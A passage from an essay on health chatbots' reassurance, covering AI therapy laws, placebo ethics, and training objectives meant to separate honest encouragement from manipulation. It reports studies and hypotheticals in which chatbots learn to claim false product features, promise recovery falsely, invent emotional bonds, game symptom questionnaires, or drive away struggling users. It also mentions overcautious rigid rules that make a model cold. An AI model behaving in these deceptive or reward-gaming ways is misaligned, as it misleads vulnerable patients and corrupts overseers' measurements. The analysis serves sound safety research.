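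According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), the bans should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease. These practices must follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example by having the patient's explicit consent. This protects a therapist's program that deliberately makes a patient anxious so that the patient can practice coping. It offers little protection to deceptive placebos, because medical standards generally require consent. Faria and colleagues summarize a comparison of France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, which found that consent laws often regulate placebos indirectly. It is less clear whether the recital protects a wellness app that never claims to treat a disease.

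Of the six messages, the silence about fainting probably comes closest to the EU ban, because it could lead to serious harm. "This will work for you" would probably fall outside the ban unless it led her to give up an effective treatment. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

Several US states have passed laws specifically about AI therapy or companionship:

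- Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and similar support, but it may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt.
- Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.
- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and restricts the sale of users' data and the use of their messages to target advertising.
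- New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.
- California requires a similar procedure, and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human. Another law bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

California requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A patient there can therefore receive a sympathetic message under a doctor's name without being told that an AI wrote it.

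Most of these provisions cover what the chatbot is and who may offer therapy, and few address whether its reassurance is accurate. In most states, a general chatbot that discloses it is an AI could promise recovery without clearly breaking any of them, although consumer law may apply if a company advertises a result it can't support.

### The wrong of withholding reassurance

If a company worried about manipulation trains its chatbot never to reassure anyone, the chatbot will sometimes withhold reassurance that is true and useful. Suppose a woman writes during a panic attack that she thinks she is dying. A doctor has checked her heart, and her symptoms are the same as in earlier attacks. The chatbot could truthfully tell her that panic attacks feel dangerous but usually peak within minutes and then pass. If it says only that it is not a doctor, it leaves her frightened.

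Staying silent about a real benefit can wrong the patient, because silence can take away some of that benefit, as the hidden morphine infusions showed. Howick argues that medical ethics has concentrated on whether patients receive information and neglected the harm done by how they receive it. He adds that forcing warnings on people who don't want them also violates their autonomy. In *When Respecting Autonomy Is Harmful*, Fortunato, Wasserman and Menkes go further and propose guidelines for withholding information about side effects when a nocebo effect is likely.

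Reassurance also raises a question of fairness. Blease cites research in which doctors communicated less well with patients from marginalized groups, showed them less empathy and used more negative framing. A chatbot can't see a patient's skin color or weight, so it could treat people more evenly. In a 2024 KFF survey that she cites, 51% of Black adults and 44% of Hispanic adults trusted health advice from AI, compared with 29% of White adults. People who trust a chatbot more could benefit more from honest encouragement, but they are also more exposed to false comfort.

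The duty to reassure therefore covers only what the evidence supports, and it has exceptions. For example, someone with OCD who asks the same question for the tenth time may be better off without another answer. How serious it is to withhold comfort also depends on how much the comfort helps, and researchers have barely measured this for chatbots. But when the woman asks whether the course will work for her, the chatbot can reassure her without promising that it will. It can tell her that about half of people improve a lot, that nobody can know in advance whether she will be one of them, and that the first lesson takes twenty minutes if she wants to try it.

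## Training objectives that could separate honest encouragement from manipulation

A chatbot will reliably give the woman that honest answer only if its training makes such answers more common than false promises. Training adjusts a model to raise some quantity, called the *training objective*, so the model becomes more likely to write whatever raises it. A developer could therefore discourage manipulation without defining it, by finding an objective that manipulation doesn't raise.

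The table applies seven objectives to the six messages about the anxiety course from the previous section. "Yes" means that training would probably make the message more common than a plain alternative, and "no" means less common. For the success rate and the candle, the alternative is to leave them out. The other alternatives are:

- for "nine in ten", giving the figure both ways
- for "This will work for you", the success rate
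- for "I have worried about you all day", a reminder about Tuesday's lesson
- for silence about the fainting, advice to get it checked

| What training rewards | Success rate | "Nine in ten" | Candle | "This will work" | "I have worried" | Silence about fainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval right after the reply | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Self-reported symptoms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
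| Later and objective outcomes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | No |
| Those outcomes, minus a penalty for overstatement | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| Benefit through true beliefs or actual treatment only | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| Approval after learning how the message was meant to work | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Written principles, scored by a grader | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |

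These entries are judgments, not measurements. Approval does badly for the reasons given earlier.

### Rewarding recovery

One alternative to rewarding approval is to train the chatbot to reduce the anxiety the woman came for help with, as measured by a weekly questionnaire. A reply that pleases her for only five minutes would then get little reward. But expectation changes self-reported symptoms more than other outcomes, so this objective also rewards raising her hopes, whether or not they are justified.

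In the asthma trial, the placebo inhaler's benefit over no treatment was 83% of the drug's by patients' own ratings ((45 − 21) ÷ (50 − 21)), but it had no benefit by lung measurements. A chatbot trained on patients' ratings would be rewarded nearly as much for making people feel less breathless as for getting them to use a drug that opens their airways. If many people ignored its reminders to use the drug, it could get more reward from comforting them.

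A chatbot that gives the symptom questionnaire itself could learn to get better answers by asking when a patient is having a good evening, or by mentioning her progress first. A separate program that asks at fixed times would prevent this. Developers still need self-reports, because pain and anxiety are largely what the patient says they are.

Later and objective outcomes are harder to influence with words alone. For a patient with panic attacks, they could include whether she rides the bus six months later and whether she has needed emergency care. Training on these outcomes can also discourage an AI from staying silent when a patient who mentions fainting should see a doctor, but only if the developer gives rare harms enough weight. Suppose 1 in 200 people who mention fainting has a dangerous heart problem, and the developer subtracts one point for each of the other 199 who worries needlessly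 after being advised to see a doctor. Training will favor silence unless the developer subtracts more than 199 points for a missed heart problem.

Missing data are another problem, since most of the Wysa users described earlier never answered the second survey. If the developer ignores users who leave, a chatbot can raise its average by driving away those who are doing badly. If the developer counts users who leave as not improved, the chatbot can raise its average by keeping them from leaving, and messages like "I have worried about you all day" may be effective at that.

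In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of ratings matters. They trained small language models as shopping assistants that could see each product's features when the customer could not. The training used ratings given either straight after the conversation or after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a new television had the 8K resolution the customer needed. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. Training on immediate ratings taught the assistant to claim features that the products lacked.

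The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

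People could not tell the difference at first, so a company that relied on immediate ratings would miss the problem. However, the people who bought nothing learned nothing more about what they had passed up. Similarly, if a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor, that person may never learn what the visit would have found.

Liang and colleagues assume that a customer's beliefs after the conversation affect the outcome only through what the customer does next. That is reasonable for a television, which has 8K resolution or lacks it whatever the customer believes. In health care, placebo effects violate this assumption, because believing in a treatment can itself relieve symptoms. If a false promise does help more people recover, an objective that counts only recoveries will reward the promise, however long the developer waits to count them.

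### A penalty for overstatement

A developer could reward recovery but subtract a penalty for overstating people's chances. The following example is an illustration built for the purpose, not any developer's method. It uses the invented curve from earlier, f(e) = 0.4 + 0.3e, for which the honest figure is 0.571. With a penalty on the square of the overstatement, the reward is:

reward = f(e) − λ × (e − f(e))²

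= 0.4 + 0.3e − λ × (0.7e − 0.4)²

The weight λ sets how strongly the reward penalizes overstatement. The reward is highest where its slope, 0.3 − 1.4λ × (0.7e − 0.4), is zero, which gives e = 0.571 + 0.306 ÷ λ. When this exceeds 1, the model outputs 1.

| Weight λ | Chance the model states | Chance people then have | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.663 | 0.214 |
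| 10 | 0.602 | 0.581 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.002 |

As the weight grows, the model gets closer to the honest figure but never quite reaches it, because a very small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty. This is also true of accuracy scoring, but here the exaggeration also improves recovery to some extent.

A penalty proportional to the overstatement solves this. Above the honest figure, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points of recovery and 0.7 points of overstatement, so exaggeration lowers the model's score once the penalty's weight exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7. Below the honest figure, there is no overstatement to penalize, and a higher forecast increases recovery. With a weight above 3/7, the model's best forecast is therefore the honest figure, 0.571, and the objective discourages excessive caution as well as false promises.

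The necessary weight depends on how strongly belief affects recovery. If the curve has a slope of 0.1, any weight above 1/9 is enough, but a slope of 0.6 requires a weight above 1.5. Since researchers rarely know the slope, a developer would have to choose a generous weight.

The developer must also calculate the penalty for groups of people, because an individual either recovers or doesn't. Suppose the developer instead subtracted a weight times the forecast e from the model's reward for each person who didn't recover. The average reward would be f(e) − weight × e × (1 − f(e)). The model would maximize this by forecasting certain recovery if the weight is below 1, and no chance of recovery if it is above 1. Using groups avoids this problem, but the groups have to be large. Even with 1,000 people who hold the same belief, the measured recovery rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage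 points, which is more than the overstatement at λ = 10.

A model could also avoid the penalty by never giving a figure. "I have a really good feeling about this" raises hopes without making a checkable forecast. The developer would need to ask a sample of users how likely they thought they were to recover after reading the reply, and penalize the gap between that belief and the recovery rate. This would be a rough measure, because many people are bad at putting numbers on their expectations.

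Even a perfect measure would miss the false statement "I have worried about you all day", because it isn't about her chance of recovery. Honesty still leads to fewer recoveries in this example.

### Counting only some routes to recovery

A developer could remove the chatbot's reward for giving false hope rather than add a penalty for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to do this. In the paper, a part of the world is "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

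The simplest example is a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A program with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the program did. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the program goes the long way.

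The woman's expectation could play the same role as the person on the path. Suppose that after the chatbot teaches her a breathing exercise, her chance of recovery is 0.5 + 0.3e, where e is the chance she expects. Suppose also that she expects a 50% chance if the chatbot says nothing about results. The last two columns show how much recovery the chatbot gets credit for under two versions of the objective.

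| Reply | Chance she expects | Chance she has | Credit, ignoring changes in belief | Credit, counting true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the exercise only | 50% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Also gives the honest figure | 71.4% | 71.4% | 65% | 71.4% |
| Also promises recovery | 100% | 80% | 65% | 65% |

The first version follows the original proposal. Neither the promise nor the honest figure earns extra reward, so the chatbot has no reason to encourage her at all. It also has no reason to warn her about fainting, because a warning helps only by changing what she believes. For a chatbot that works through words, ignoring all changes in belief removes the incentive to deceive, but also most of the value of honest advice.

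The second version, an adaptation, counts the effect of a belief only if the belief is true. It rewards the honest figure and the warning, and gives no credit for the promise. But it restores the chatbot's incentive to influence her beliefs, so someone has to check which are true, including those she forms without being told them outright.

"Actual treatment" also needs a careful definition. If a false promise persuades a patient to practice her exercises, she gets real treatment because of a false belief. The original method gives no credit for anything that results from her beliefs, so it would not count this practice. A looser rule that counted all practice would reward any lie that got her to do the exercises.

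Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. Experiments alone also can't identify how much of an outcome came through each path, except for effects within a single step. Researchers would need to know how the woman would have fared if she had heard the promise but kept the expectation she would have had without it. They could calculate this for simulated patients, but only by assuming how belief affects recovery, which they don't know.

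Removing an incentive to influence people also doesn't prevent a system from influencing them by accident. In a simulation of article recommendations, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but some drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. Similarly, a chatbot that isn't rewarded for creating false hope might still create it by sounding fluent and confident.

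### Approval after an explanation

Developers could also keep asking for users' approval, but only after explaining how the message was meant to work. The woman might read, "In tests, people who saw the sentence about worrying came back more often. The chatbot does nothing between your messages." She would then say whether she was glad the chatbot had written that sentence. Most people would probably approve of the candle, since they would learn nothing new from its explanation, but many would object to the invented worry.

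No published study appears to have trained a health chatbot this way. The shopping experiment comes closest, but its customers learned how their purchases had turned out, not why the assistant had praised them.

A separate team or program would have to write the explanation, based on the message's effects in tests. If the chatbot being trained wrote it, training would improve the chatbot's excuses. Someone who wants reassurance may still approve of a harmful reply after reading the explanation. But explaining that repeated reassurance can strengthen a compulsion might help, since many people in the OCD forum described earlier already suspected this and wanted to stop.

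The main difficulty is deciding when to ask users whether they approve of the messages. If the developer asks at the end of treatment, people who have recovered may forgive a false promise, while those who haven't may resent an honest forecast. On the 0.4 + 0.3e curve, 70% of those promised certain recovery do recover, so the promise could still earn plenty of approval. Asking at the start avoids this problem but may take away the comfort the messages provide. As a compromise, the developer could explain the messages early to a small random sample of users and train on their answers.

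Many users may not want an explanation. In the Swedish social anxiety trial, only about 20% of participants accepted the offer to learn who had written their feedback. A chatbot trained on the answers of the few who accept such offers might suit curious or suspicious people better than everyone else.

### Written principles and tests of compliance

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and have people or other models score its replies against that document. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

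OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, rebuilds the Spec on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

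*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec stating that a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails where its abilities are most needed. According to the same passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, but must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. A chatbot therefore couldn't justify a false promise by predicting that the woman would later be grateful for it.

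The commitments on manipulation are older. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists principles for all uses of its models, one of which rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these principles did not change in 2026. For products such as ChatGPT, the 2025 version also commits OpenAI to providing easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which she would not get if fainting went unmentioned. It also discourages language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

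Some honesty rules have been weaker because users could override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* covers two such defaults in the February 2025 version of the spec, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". Overriding them makes sense for someone who wants help rehearsing a play. It is less clear how the model should respond when a frightened person writes "just tell me I'll be fine", since the person could be asking for comfort or for the truth.

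Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about small lies. It asks the model not to tell even white lies, or to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The model may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It can offer emotional support, but it should care whether the person has other support, and any reliance on it should be the kind the person would endorse on reflection. If the model would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or expects them to be upset on finding out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This is close to asking for the person's approval after an explanation, except that the model has to guess their answer.

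The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. One reason it gives, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they say.

Both texts clearly count against saying "This will work for you" or "I have worried about you all day". Graders could reasonably disagree about "Nine in ten people don't feel more anxious", because the constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasize out of compassion but forbids misleading framing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) allowed for such cases by letting its AI grader answer "ambiguous" when the Spec was unclear.

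Principles can also make a chatbot cold. The Decoder reports Anthropic's example of a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. Anthropic thinks such rigid rules can backfire because a model may learn to protect itself instead of helping the person. A grader can make the opposite mistake, as the supportiveness guide described earlier did when it rewarded validation. A grader also needs data on how many people improve to judge whether "half of people improve a lot" is honest.

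Published tests suggest that models follow these texts most of the time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of GPT-5 Thinking's lead may come from grading its own answers leniently.

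Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. With fewer than three conversations per point, mostly simple everyday ones, the test is weak evidence of how a model treats someone who has asked for reassurance every night for a month. The test also predates the October revision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version and is exploring new training methods.

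Outside researchers found something similar in older models. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their developers' published principles, also using language models as judges. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on an earlier version of its constitution. These averages don't show how often a model gives sick people false hope.

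### A trial of two objectives

A useful trial would compare two versions of a chatbot trained from the same model. Researchers could train one on the tempting objective of lowering self-reported anxiety after a week. They could train the other on the more careful objective of improving outcomes after three months, with a penalty proportional to any overstatement. Both would teach the same eight-week course and follow the same fixed rules about emergencies.

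The penalty requires an estimate of how belief affects recovery. To get one without lying, researchers could first randomly assign people to hear the true success rate, a true explanation of why the exercises work, or neither. They would ask everyone what chance they thought they had of recovering and later count how many recovered. True statements would probably shift beliefs less than false ones, so this stage would need many people, and its results might not apply to very high expectations.

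Researchers should also train each version several times. Two training runs with the same objective can produce different models, so if each version is trained only once, a difference between them might not come from their objectives.

In the main trial, people with panic attacks would be randomly assigned to one of the two versions. After the first conversation, they would estimate their chance of recovering. Three months later, assessors who didn't know which version each person had used would judge whether that person had recovered, partly by seeing whether they could do something they had been avoiding, such as riding a bus. The overstatement would be the average estimate minus the recovery rate.

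Suppose the symptom-trained version leaves people expecting a 90% chance and the penalized version leaves them expecting the accurate figure. The number of people needed depends on the true curve.

| True curve | Recovery, symptom-trained | Recovery, penalized | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.3e | 67% | 57% | about 380 |
| 0.5 + 0.1e | 59% | 56% | about 3,200 |

These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in recovery, before allowing for dropouts or differences between copies. The difference in honesty would be much easier to detect, because the symptom-trained version would overstate people's chances by 23 points on the first curve and 31 on the second. A trial with 380 people per group could therefore show that one version was more honest without showing whether its honesty had prevented a few recoveries.

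The trial should also look for harms that neither training objective measures. Researchers could send both versions of the chatbot scripted messages in which a patient mentions fainting or chest pain. Honest figures might put some people off, so researchers could count how many gave up before the first lesson and ask those who did whether the chatbot had seemed cold. Six months later, they could offer everyone a second course and ask how much people expected from it, to see whether earlier disappointment had reduced their trust.

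Participants would have to know that the two versions were trained differently and that one might be too optimistic. That warning could make them more skeptical than ordinary users, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Clinicians outside the research team should read samples of the conversations throughout the study and be able to withdraw either version.
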